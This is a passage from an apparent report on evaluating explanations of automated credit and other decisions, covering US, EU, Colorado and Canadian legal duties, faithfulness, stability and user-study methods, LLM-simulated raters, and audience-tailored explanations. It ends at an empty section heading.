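The official commentary on Regulation B also gives lenders some choice in how they pick the main reasons from a credit score. They may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for debt and 10 for credit history. If all applicants average 35 and 18, the larger shortfall is in debt. If applicants who only just passed average 24 and 20, the larger shortfall is in credit history. Both answers are lawful, so the evaluator should ask which comparison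 the bank uses and whether it uses the same one for everybody.

### Colorado's draft rules

On 6 October 2026, Colorado published an interim draft of the rules to implement its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill summarises a comment filed on the draft later that month. Thornhill's main concern is that naming a category of data gives people nothing to challenge.

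In Thornhill's example, a job applicant who learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve can dispute the record or the way the employer applied the rule. Learning only that the employer considered "employment information" gives the applicant nothing specific to dispute. Thornhill also wants reviewers to have the authority to change the decision, and wants records of what they actually considered. An evaluator should not treat these proposals or the interim draft as settled law. The proposals are still a good test of any refusal letter, because a bank that gives the recorded and required values has told the applicant what to check.

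### A supervisor as the recipient

In Canada, the recipient of an explanation is sometimes the financial regulator. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The relevant guideline, E-23 on model risk, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under it, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions expects institutions to keep track of their models, including AI, rate their risks, validate them independently and monitor them in use.

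The supervisor needs to know how the bank chose the model, where it performs badly, who approved it and what would make the bank withdraw it. Good refusal letters alone would not meet these expectations. To prepare, the evaluator can pick a model from the bank's inventory and ask someone who did not build it to answer those questions using only the records. This would also show whether the bank depends on one developer's memory.

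### Can an explanation be lawful and still useless?

Several works from 2026 argue that an explanation can satisfy the law without helping the person who receives it. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction". Consumers may learn only that a bank used an AI system, or may receive weights and formulas that they can't connect to their own situation. Researchers showed lawyers the output of common explanation methods, which were passages of text with the words that influenced the system's output highlighted. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure how to interpret it.

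Górski's remedy is to give consumers a justification as well as a technical explanation. We expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not an account of which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert witness still has to give reasons for the ruling, and Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score. A refused applicant should learn which facts the bank relied on, which rules it applied and why those rules led to a refusal.

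This describes well what a letter should contain and supports Kolarova and Schmude's case for explaining the norms behind a decision. But a bank could justify a refusal with a sensible argument about debt and income when the decision depended mostly on postcode. The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" guards against this, so any justification still needs a faithfulness test. The ruling also partly answers Górski's complaint, because a letter full of weights and formulas that the applicant cannot understand does not satisfy the GDPR.

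The law allows explanations to be written for an "average" customer rather than for each reader, as *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) points out. A letter that most applicants understand could therefore be lawful and still fail someone who reads poorly or has unusual finances.

### What popular methods cannot show

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider an applicant who believes that she would have repaid the loan and needs evidence that the bank was wrong about her. They prove that three popular methods (counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors) cannot provide this evidence by themselves, even when the applicant's intuitions about lending are correct. Anchors looks for conditions that almost always lead the model to the same output.

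Suppose the bank writes, "With $200 more income you would have got the loan." The applicant objects that someone earning $200 more is almost the same as her, so the bank should treat them alike. If she is right, the model made a mistake about one of them. But the mistake might be approving the other person, in which case the bank was correct to refuse her.

LIME provides even weaker evidence. Its explanation might imply that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, which seems absurd. If her intuition is right and LIME approximates the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some case near hers. But that error could be too small to change anyone's decision.

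Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the bank's own standards:

- The bank used wrong data about the applicant, and the correct data would reverse the decision.
- The applicant has relevant evidence that the model did not consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- Other models, built in the same way and equally well supported, disagree about the applicant.

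The last of these can give the applicant a minimum probability that the decision about her is wrong. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 equally good models by varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 60 would refuse her and 40 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her. This assumes that her data is accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

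The proofs are a serious problem for anyone who treats a counterfactual as sufficient grounds for an appeal. The best reply is that an explanation can be useful without proving anything. If a letter names an unpaid debt as the main reason and the applicant has a receipt showing she paid it, she knows which document to send. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves accept that a sign of error nearby can be a starting point. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that counterfactuals appear to avoid some common criticisms of the right to explanation, such as that laypeople lack the statistical and subject knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms.

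The counterfactual that the CJEU suggested is a reasonable minimum, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs more. The bank should also show her the data it used and let her see what the model would do with corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend both, and argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the kinds of evidence they identify. The ruling clearly supports access to the data but does not mention telling applicants how often equally good models disagree, so a bank that did so would go beyond what the CJEU has required.

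A bank with a complex model may struggle to meet even the minimum. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that only simple models can have useful local explanations for every case. If so, a bank that cannot usefully explain some refusals may have to change its model, since the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse.

Research gives banks limited help in choosing a lawful explanation method. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research papers meant to connect law with explainable AI fail to do so. This finding doesn't cover the letters that banks send. Some studies try to close the gap. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of law, including data protection and product liability. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods*, a legal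 expert sorted the AI Act's requirements partly by who receives the explanation, and the researchers ranked methods by how well they met those requirements. A bank can use such a ranking to decide which method to try first, but the ranking can't establish that a particular letter works.

### Recipients, duties and tests

| Recipient | Duty | Test |
|---|---|---|
| EU applicant refused by an automated decision | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), in force: explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Check the reasons against the model, then ask readers what they could dispute |
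| EU consumer whose credit assessment involved automation | Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8), since 20 November 2026: explain the assessment and review it on request | Follow a request from the letter to a reviewer who can change the result |
| Person affected by another decision based on a high-risk system | AI Act Article 86, on a plain reading since 2 August 2026: explain the system's role and the decision's main elements | Ask readers what the system did and what a person did |
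| Organisation using a high-risk system | AI Act Article 13, from 2 December 2027: the provider supplies usable instructions | Have staff interpret a score using only the documents |
| Refused US applicant | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in force: give the specific main reasons | Check that the stated factors lowered the score most, using a fixed comparison |
| Canadian financial supervisor | Guideline E-23, from 1 May 2027: manage and document model risk | Have an outsider answer the supervisor's likely questions from the records |

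## Choosing measures and participants

An evaluator can check by computer whether the reasons in a refusal letter match the model, but needs readers to find out what an applicant could dispute. Measures for most other criteria also require either computation alone or human participants. A bank can test faithfulness and stability on past files before any applicant sees an explanation. To measure understanding, reliance and actionability, it has to recruit participants, because these criteria depend on what people do with the explanation.

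*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) recommends testing the parts of an explanation system separately as well as together. These parts include the algorithm that computes the reasons and the letter or screen that presents them. If applicants misread a letter, a bank that has already tested the algorithm can look for the fault in the wording.

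### Faithfulness

A faithfulness test changes the input that an explanation names and checks whether the model's output changes. Suppose each refusal letter names one input as the main reason. For 200 refused files, the evaluator replaces that input with a neutral value, such as the average for approved applicants, and runs the model again. The evaluator then repeats this on the original files with a randomly chosen input. If replacing the named input lowers the estimated risk by 7 points on average and replacing the random one lowers it by 1, the letters name inputs that matter to the model. If both lower it by about 2, the letters do no better than naming inputs at random.

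Stumpf and colleagues suggest asking whether an explanation that names several inputs is comprehensive (it includes everything critical to the output) and sufficient (the inputs it names are enough to produce the output). To test comprehensiveness, the evaluator neutralises every input the explanation names, and the refusal should disappear. To test sufficiency, the evaluator neutralises only the other inputs, and the refusal should remain.

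In the earlier example with two inputs, a letter that gave debt as the only reason would pass the first test, because without the debt the estimate falls to 12 percent, below the bank's limit of 20. It would fail the second, because debt alone raises the estimate to only 16 percent.

Changing inputs one at a time can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and the model's output for them means little. The test can also miss an important input when another input carries similar information. If the file contains both salary and monthly deposits, neutralising the salary may barely change the estimate, so the evaluator should change related inputs together.

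*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes another test, which looks for two cases with different results that match on everything the explanation mentions. If the bank refused one applicant for "high debt and a short credit history" and approved another with the same debt and history, the letter left out whatever made the difference. A bank can search its records for such pairs automatically, and they are easy to show to a manager who prefers examples to averages.

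### Stability

To test stability, the evaluator compares the explanations for pairs of similar files that received the same decision. This requires one measure of similarity for the files and another for the explanations. Stumpf and colleagues point out that people may have to help define similarity. A loan officer might see no difference between two applicants whose incomes are $50 apart, but a large one between a salaried applicant and a self-employed applicant with the same income.

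*XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compares feature attributions by the full set of weights, by the order of the inputs, and by how many of the top inputs match. If two nearly identical applicants each get five reasons and three of them match, the overlap is 60 percent. Overlap is the most relevant comparison for a refusal letter, because the applicant sees the reasons but not the weights.

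High stability can be a bad sign, since a method that gave every applicant the same reasons would score perfectly. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods on online payments that fraud analysts had to accept or decline. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available inputs, and one input appeared in 89.7 percent of them. The analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied so little from case to case. An evaluator should also count how many different reasons appear across a few hundred letters.

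### Understanding

An evaluator can ask people whether they understand an explanation or test whether they do. Stumpf and colleagues recommend doing both and comparing the results. In the self-report, participants rate statements such as "I understand how the model works" on a five-point scale. In the test, they answer questions that have right answers, both before and after they see the explanation.

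The seminar's report describes a scheme by the researchers Sanneman and Shah that divides such questions into three levels. For a refused applicant, they could be:

- **Perception:** What did the system do? (It estimated the risk at 24 percent, and the bank's limit is 20.)
- **Comprehension:** Why was the estimate so high?
- **Projection:** Would the estimate fall below 20 percent if the debt were $2,000 lower?

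The evaluator can get the answer to the last question by running the model. Stumpf and colleagues also suggest asking how confident people are in each answer and analysing the questions one by one. People can score well overall even if nearly all of them get the same important question wrong.

Suppose 80 of 100 readers agree that they understand a refusal letter, but only 35 can identify the change that would have led to approval. At least 45 readers wrongly believe they understand the letter, and some of them could spend months paying off the wrong debt. A bank that had only asked for ratings would have called the letter a success. Underconfidence matters too, because applicants who correctly spot a mistake in their file but doubt themselves may not report it.

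The mere presence of a reason can also affect self-reports. Sokol and Vogt mention a study in which people at a photocopier let a stranger go first after hearing a reason with no content. An evaluator can test for this effect by giving some readers a letter that explains the refusal with "Your application did not meet our lending criteria". If their ratings of understanding are as high as those for the real letter, the ratings are almost no use for judging the real letter's content.

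### Reliance

A trust questionnaire can't replace watching what people do, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. A loan officer may distrust the system's score and follow it anyway because applicants are waiting. Stumpf and colleagues list several ways to observe reliance, including games in which people bet points on the system's answer and tasks they can hand over to it entirely.

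The most useful measure for a loan officer is the switch rate, which is how often the officer changes a decision to match the system's recommendation when the two differ. The officer reads a file and decides, then sees the system's recommendation and makes a final decision. The evaluator needs past loans whose outcome the bank already knows, so that each file has a right answer.

Suppose officers disagree with the system on 100 files. They switch to its answer on 50 of them without an explanation and on 70 with one. A bank that had paid for the system and found officers ignoring it would probably be pleased. The table splits these switches by whether the system was right.

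| | Switched when the system was right (60 files) | Switched when it was wrong (40 files) | Total switches | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 40 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| With explanations | 42 | 28 | 70 | 54 |

The explanations led to two more good switches and 18 more bad ones. Without them, officers ended up right on 70 files, switching to a correct answer on 40 and resisting a wrong one on 30. With them, the total fell to 54. Evaluators should always split a switch rate into good and bad switches when they report it.

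A switch-rate study asks officers to decide before they see the score, which may make them look more careful than they are at work if they normally see it as soon as they open a file. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did best when they had to make their own decision before seeing the system's. The bank could run a second group that sees the score first and count how many of the system's wrong recommendations each group accepts. It could also show the score later in everyday use.

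### Actionability

Evaluators can test actionability by checking whether people can name the right next step and whether they then take it. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* provides a helpful catalogue of 60 actions and 12 categories of information that people relied on to take them. The researchers built the catalogue from what nine doctors and five teachers described in interviews, where they imagined using an AI system at work. The doctors chose drug doses and the teachers placed students in computer science courses, using a mock screen.

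| Theme | Categories of information | What a loan officer might want |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | Variables used; alternative outcomes | Which entries raised the score, and what a smaller loan would have done |
| How people made the model | Specification; makers' assumptions; data sources | Whether the developers assumed that applicants have a salary |
| The user's surroundings | Trusted outside sources; qualifications; other users' experiences; relationships with other users | The bank's lending policy, and how colleagues handled similar files |
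| Accountability | Ways to get support; consequences for the user; consequences for others | Whom to tell about an error, and how soon they will reply |

Of the 60 actions, 13 are interactions with the system, such as asking it for more information, and 17 take place outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are mental, such as recognising an option or setting expectations. Mental actions came up 2,190 times in the interviews, compared with 200 for interactions and 270 for outside actions. Counting clicks would therefore miss most of what these professionals said they did with information. But the participants described what they would do with a screen that did not respond. Also, "trusting the system more" counts as a mental action whether or not that trust is justified.

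The catalogue's main use is to compare the actions designers expect with the ones people choose. A bank can do this for a refusal letter in four steps.

1. Match each item in the letter to the action it should support, such as sending a tax return to correct a recorded income of $0.
2. Give the letter to people in the applicant's position and ask what they would do next, before showing them any options.
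3. Run the model to see whether the step they chose would change the result.
4. Contact them a few weeks later to find out whether they did it, and what stopped them if they did not.

Evaluators often leave out the last step because it is slow. But an applicant may correctly say that she would send a tax return and then find that the letter gives no address. The doctors and teachers had similar worries about what would happen after they reported a problem. One teacher would lose faith in a system if a correction took a semester, because students need their placements now.

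The catalogue does not come from people assessed by an AI system, so an evaluator should treat it as a set of prompts and expect refused applicants to add to it.

### Inspection without participants

Evaluators can answer some questions by checking a system against a standard, without running a model or a user study. IEEE 7001-2021, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers autonomous systems such as automated vehicles and care robots. *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI* (2024) notes that it also addresses recommender systems and chatbots for medical diagnosis. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the standard's levels of transparency as measurable and testable, and explains that they can be used to assess an existing system or set requirements for a new one.

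The standard has a separate scale for each of five stakeholder groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winikoff and colleagues summarise the scale for end users, which would look like this for a loan officer:

- **Level 0:** The officer gets no information.
- **Level 1:** A manual describes how the system works in general and, where relevant, what data it uses.
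- **Level 2:** The officer can explore the same information interactively.
- **Level 3:** The officer can ask why a particular applicant received a particular score.
- **Level 4:** The officer can ask what the score would be if the loan were smaller.
- **Level 5:** The system explains continuously and adapts to the officer's needs and situation.

Safety certifiers need to know how the developers verified the system, and accident investigators need a recording of what it did, like an aircraft's black box. The refused applicant does not fit neatly into any of the five groups. The wider public is the closest, but the bank owes an applicant much more than it owes the general public.

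These levels describe which questions a system can answer, so a system that answers every "why" question with an invented reason could still appear to reach level 3. Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet, which they designed to complement the standard, addresses this directly. It is a single page that records:

- whether the source code and training data are available, and whether the evaluator can talk to the developers and to trusted experts in the field
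- whether the explanations are reliable (low or high), and what anyone has done to make sure of it
- whether there is information on how the system works and how well it works
- whether explanations of single cases are interactive, suit different people, and indicate their confidence and how far they generalise
- what the explanations refer to, such as examples, features or goals
- which questions the system can answer, such as "why", "why not", "what if" and "how could I get a different result"
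- whether the system produces explanations automatically or someone has to put them together

The evaluator first identifies the stakeholders, their goals and the acceptable level of risk, because a description that is adequate for a user may not be nearly detailed enough for a certifier. The evaluator then gets most of the answers by asking the developers and trying out the system. A separate checklist covers the system's limits. For example, a loan model may suit only salaried applicants. A bank that had completed that item honestly might have noticed the problem before refusing the self-employed applicant.

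Winikoff and colleagues filled in the scoresheet for six systems, including ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for visitors to a city and then explain its choices. It did better than they expected and answered a wide range of questions. However, they found no information on steps to ensure that its explanations reflected its actual reasons, so they marked the reliability of the explanations as a problem.

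Only its creators have used the scoresheet so far, so nobody knows whether two evaluators would fill it in the same way for the same system. A bank could check this easily by having a developer and a validator complete it separately. Winikoff and colleagues also suggest that a bank could use it to specify what explanations a new loan system must provide, which would make the scoresheet part of the purchase contract.

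### When a simplified task gives the wrong answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from simplified tasks, such as predicting the model's output, carry over to real decisions. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

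In the simplified version, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the realistic version, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation and explanations, 19 had only its recommendation, and 18 had no help.

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. When predicting the AI's answer, 62 percent preferred the similar meals and 58 percent trusted that version more. When making their own decisions, 63 percent preferred the ingredient lists and 65 percent trusted those more. An evaluator who had run only the cheaper prediction study would have chosen the explanation that most people liked less when making their own decisions.

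Choosing the explanation people preferred would also have been a mistake in the realistic task. Both types of explanation led to similar accuracy overall, but when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63 percent of the time when shown similar meals and 48 percent when shown ingredient lists, which they preferred. This difference appears only when the results are split by whether the AI was right.

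Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People who have to predict an AI's answer must study its explanation, but people making a decision can skip it. In a follow-up, 11 people made the realistic decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as in the simplified task. Talking through their reasoning probably made them pay more attention. So an evaluator who asks loan officers to think aloud may learn how they reason, but should not use the same session to measure how often they catch errors.

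The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. The participants were online workers with little at stake, so the exact percentages will not apply to loan officers. But the study shows that testing with a simplified task can lead evaluators to choose the wrong explanation, which is reason enough to run at least a small check on the real task.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

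Using professionals and real cases helps, but it isn't enough. Jesus and colleagues worked with three fraud analysts at an online retailer, who reviewed payments that the company's model was unsure about. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's fraud score, and finally both with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. They were 62 percent accurate with the data alone, 51 percent with the score, and between 57 and 60 percent with explanations. The score seemed to reduce accuracy and the explanations seemed to restore part of it, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

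*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with the same three analysts and new payments. Half of the payments in the first experiment were fraudulent, but the new one used the real rate of 15 percent. It also let analysts pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two placebo conditions were added, one with explanations that named random inputs and one with explanations that named irrelevant inputs, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Analysts reviewed 500 payments under each condition.

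Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is this rare, because an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85 percent of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. They set the cost of missed fraud at three times the payment's value and the cost of a blocked honest purchase at 0.8 times its value, since some customers pay another way or come back later.

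| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Revenue lost, second experiment | Seconds per decision, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| SHAP added | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| TreeInterpreter added | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| LIME added | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
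| Random explanation added | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Irrelevant explanation added | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time the score helped, mainly by making analysts faster. Taken together, the explanations slowed analysts down again without significantly improving their decisions, and analysts did about as well with placebo explanations. LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition but also the highest share of lost revenue, so it could have appeared to be the best or the worst method, depending on the measure.

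The analysts were sure of their decision more often with a real explanation (between 27 and 36 percent of the time) than with the score alone (24 percent). They also rated the placebo explanations as much poorer information, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this made no measurable difference to what they decided.

The study had only three analysts, so its results are evidence about one team, and they do not prove that the explanations had no benefit. The order of the conditions may also have mattered. SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the placebos were the last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. A bank with only a few loan officers can avoid this problem by mixing the conditions, showing each officer some files with explanations and some without throughout the study.

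Amarasinghe and colleagues also criticise an earlier study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in oxygen better with an AI system that included SHAP explanations. The study compared them only with anaesthetists who had no AI help, so the improvement might have come entirely from the system's predictions. A bank therefore needs to compare at least three conditions: the file alone, the file with the score, and the file with the score and an explanation. Adding a fourth condition with a placebo explanation takes little extra work.

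Both fraud experiments are now several years old, and research since then has produced mixed results. In a 2024 review, Sokol and Vogt found cases in which explanations helped less than researchers had hoped, had no effect or did harm. They also noted that realistic studies can reach very different results from simplified ones. But Fleischhauer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and others that, according to its title, found that explainable AI improves task performance when people and AI work together. Because results differ so much between settings, a bank can't assume that a method that worked elsewhere will help its own officers.

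### Language models as simulated stakeholders

Fleischhauer and colleagues tried a much cheaper substitute for participants. They asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, to rate explanations as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user would. A short instruction described each role. The end user, for example, had no technical background and wanted a clear, simple explanation.

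The explanations came from five methods. SHAP, LIME and the counterfactual method DiCE explained single predictions. Partial dependence plots and permutation importance described the whole model. The plots show how predictions change as one input changes, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy drops when someone shuffles an input's values. The language model rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on simplicity, clarity, adequacy for the task, trust calibration, actionability, transparency, faithfulness and overall interpretability. It produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

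SHAP had the highest ratings for faithfulness and transparency, DiCE for clarity and actionability, and permutation importance for simplicity. The simulated end user generally gave the lowest ratings. Its average was 1.84 points below the developer's for simplicity, 1.51 for interpretability and 1.05 for actionability. The roles differed much less on faithfulness and transparency.

To check these ratings, the researchers recruited 48 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each rated six explanations of one case, in which a model predicted whether a telecom customer would leave. The human and simulated ratings had a correlation of 0.693, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This seemingly strong correlation is based on only 32 pairs of averages, from four text explanations rated on eight qualities.

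Some of the agreement may also come from how people and the language model rate each quality overall, rather than how they compare explanations. If both tend to give high marks for clarity and low marks for transparency, their ratings will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest. For actionability, the correlation across the four explanations was −0.894, so the language model ranked them in nearly the opposite order from people. Four explanations are too few to establish a pattern, but the disagreement matters because a refused applicant needs actionability most.

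The human check does not confirm the gaps between roles, because Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged the human ratings over all 48 people and the simulated ratings over all four roles. They also did not recruit separate groups of developers, managers and end users. A language model told it has no technical background may be reproducing a stereotype. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) compared three real stakeholder groups and found their transparency needs more alike than different, although current practices serve some groups much better than others.

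A language model that sees only an explanation also cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful to the model it describes. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had almost no relationship (−0.127) with a test that removes the most important inputs first and measures how the output changes. The instructions named the explanation method, so its ratings may partly reflect SHAP's reputation. Ratings also depend on which language model gives them. When the researchers repeated the text-only ratings with two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed fairly well on interpretability (0.673), but Claude and Mistral Small 4 did not agree at all (−0.015).

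Sokol and Vogt doubt that language models can meaningfully replace people in this kind of research, because each setting is too particular. They are probably right about final tests. A simulated applicant has no debt, missing payslips or fear of another refusal, and will never fail to send a form because the branch closes at four. Simulations also cannot show how often a tired loan officer follows a wrong score.

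Simulated ratings can still save real participants' time. A bank with 20 draft letters could ask two or three different language models to point out jargon, missing contact details and contradictory advice. It should include a letter with deliberately useless reasons to test whether the models flag it, and drop drafts only for faults that a member of staff can confirm. The bank can then show the few remaining letters to real applicants, keeping the simulated ratings hidden until the applicants have answered.

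## Testing whether explanations made for one audience serve it better

Separate explanations may not work better than a shared one, even when audiences have different needs. Loan officers and refused applicants need different things from an explanation, but one clear explanation might serve both groups well, or a version written for one group might help everybody. Researchers often respond to different needs by designing separate versions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Do stakeholder needs differ?*, compared what clinicians and patients need from explanations and designed an interface for each group.

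### A design that can detect a match

A bank can test whether an explanation written for one audience serves it better by giving every version to every audience. Suppose it writes two explanations of the same refusals, one for its officers and one for applicants. The officer version lists each input with its weight in the score and the value on file. The applicant version names a change that would have led to approval. The bank gives each version to a random half of the officers and a random half of the applicants. Officers then look for errors that the evaluator has planted in the files, and applicants name something they could do to get approved. The table shows two possible results.

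| | Officer version | Applicant version |
|---|---|---|
| Result A: officers who find the error | 60% | 40% |
| Result A: applicants who name a change that works | 30% | 55% |
| Result B: officers who find the error | 60% | 70% |
| Result B: applicants who name a change that works | 30% | 55% |

In result A, each group does better with its own version, so tailoring works. In result B, the applicant version is better for both groups, so the bank should use it for everyone. If the bank had tested each group only with its own version, it would have seen 60 and 55 percent in both cases and could not have told the two results apart.

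The officers' 60 percent and the applicants' 55 percent are not comparable, because finding an error and naming a useful change may not be equally hard. The evaluator should instead compare versions within each group. Statistical software may report an "interaction" for result B, meaning that the choice of version matters more to one group than to the other (25 points for applicants, 10 for officers). But two versions are justified only if each group does better with a different one.

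The bank should also test its best general-purpose explanation, because officers and applicants might each do better with their own version than with the other group's but do best with the general one.

Such tests need a lot of people. With 50 applicants per version and success rates near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points. Cutting it to 10 points would take about 200 applicants per version. A bank may have only a dozen loan officers, but each can review many files with each version, in mixed order. Applicants can't be tested repeatedly in this way because they usually have only one refusal to think about.

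Many studies use only part of this design. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) suggests giving the same explanation to two groups, such as engineers and passengers of self-driving cars. This would show whether the groups read it differently, but not whether either would do better with a different explanation. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes one study of dermatology specialists diagnosing skin disease and another of 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, playing blackjack. Only the lay study included people who got no explanations. If explanations helped the specialists more than the card players, the difference could be due to either their expertise or the task.

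### People with and without AI training

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, crossed two audiences with three explanations. The audiences were 96 students taking an AI course and 83 online workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made exactly the same moves and differed only in how they explained them:

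- The reason-giving robot explained in everyday language why it was making a move.
- The announcing robot only named the move, as in "I will move right".
- The number robot displayed its estimates of how good each possible move was, without labels.

Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Across both groups, the reason-giving robot's odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times the announcing robot's, which were 2.66 times the number robot's. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the reason-giving robot. However, people without AI training had about twice the AI students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, and about half their odds of ranking the number robot higher.

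Both groups trusted the unlabelled numbers more than they should have. The AI students found the number robot harder to understand than the announcing robot but considered it more intelligent. The numbers could show which move the robot rated highest but not why, yet many of these students assumed they could use them to find faults, even when they couldn't make sense of the numbers. Some people without AI training reasoned that anything so hard to understand must come from a superior intelligence.

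Because the groups made the same mistake for different reasons, they may need different corrections. For people with AI training, Ehsan and colleagues suggest combining numbers with words, so that they notice how little the numbers explain. For people without it, they suggest examples in which numbers that are hard to understand turn out to be meaningless. These different needs are a better argument for tailoring explanations than the rankings are, because a bank that gave its developers more numbers just because they like them would encourage their mistake.

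The reason-giving robot's popularity is also hard to interpret. Its reasons came from a separate program that explained the moves as a person might have, whereas the numbers came from the calculation that chose the moves. The reason-giving robot also made jokes, and participants said they liked its personality. Nobody had to predict a move or repair a robot, so the study cannot show which explanation would have helped either group do either task.

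Groups also differ in what earns their trust, and tailoring explanations to that difference would be dangerous. *Transparent AI* (2025) cites research by Han and others in which lay people's trust depended on whether an explanation was faithful to the model, while domain experts' trust depended on whether it matched what they already believed. If loan officers are similar, a bank that tailored explanations to their preferences would mostly confirm their opinions about who repays.

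### One format for several groups of staff

In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) found much less need for separate versions. They worked with a car manufacturer on goodwill requests, in which a dealer asks the manufacturer to help pay for a repair that the warranty doesn't cover. A model recommends how much to pay, and an assessor decides. The researchers surveyed the assessors, the IT specialists who build the system, and a mixed group of business specialists, auditors and managers who check it.

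In the first survey, 36 staff rated several types of explanation and gave feature attributions for single requests the highest ratings. The builders and checkers strongly agreed that these were useful, and the assessors agreed less strongly. Haas and colleagues had expected the checkers to prefer global explanations, but all three groups wanted to look at particular cases. However, every type was rated favourably, and the researchers suspect that many participants had not fully understood how the types differed.

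In the second survey, 23 staff members chose among four ways of presenting SHAP values: a simple list of the main reasons, a text that set the reasons for paying against the reasons for not paying, and two kinds of chart. About half chose the for-and-against text, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The preference was statistically significant among the assessors, who made up nearly half the sample, and in the sample as a whole. There were only six builders and six checkers, so one person's choice moved a group's result by 17 percentage points, and the survey could easily have missed a real difference between them.

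The preferred text also compared the model's recommendation with the amount the dealer had requested. This may explain its broad appeal, because people in all three groups could reasonably ask why the model recommended its amount rather than the dealer's. A bank can probably give the same explanation to people in different jobs if they have the same question.

The result counts against separate versions for those employees, but it doesn't show whether customers need a different version from employees. Haas and colleagues thought that counterfactuals might appeal to dealers and car owners, who could use them to get more money, but they surveyed neither group. They also did not test whether the text improved anyone's decisions. Staff agreed that the explanation would lead them to follow the model's recommendation, but that helps only when the recommendation is right.

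Other research makes it hard to predict from a group's label which explanations it will want. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) concludes that domain experts rely more on global explanations than local ones, since they can often judge a case from the raw data. The manufacturer's assessors are also domain experts, but they favoured explanations of single cases, most likely because their job is to decide such cases.

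### Age, gender and personality

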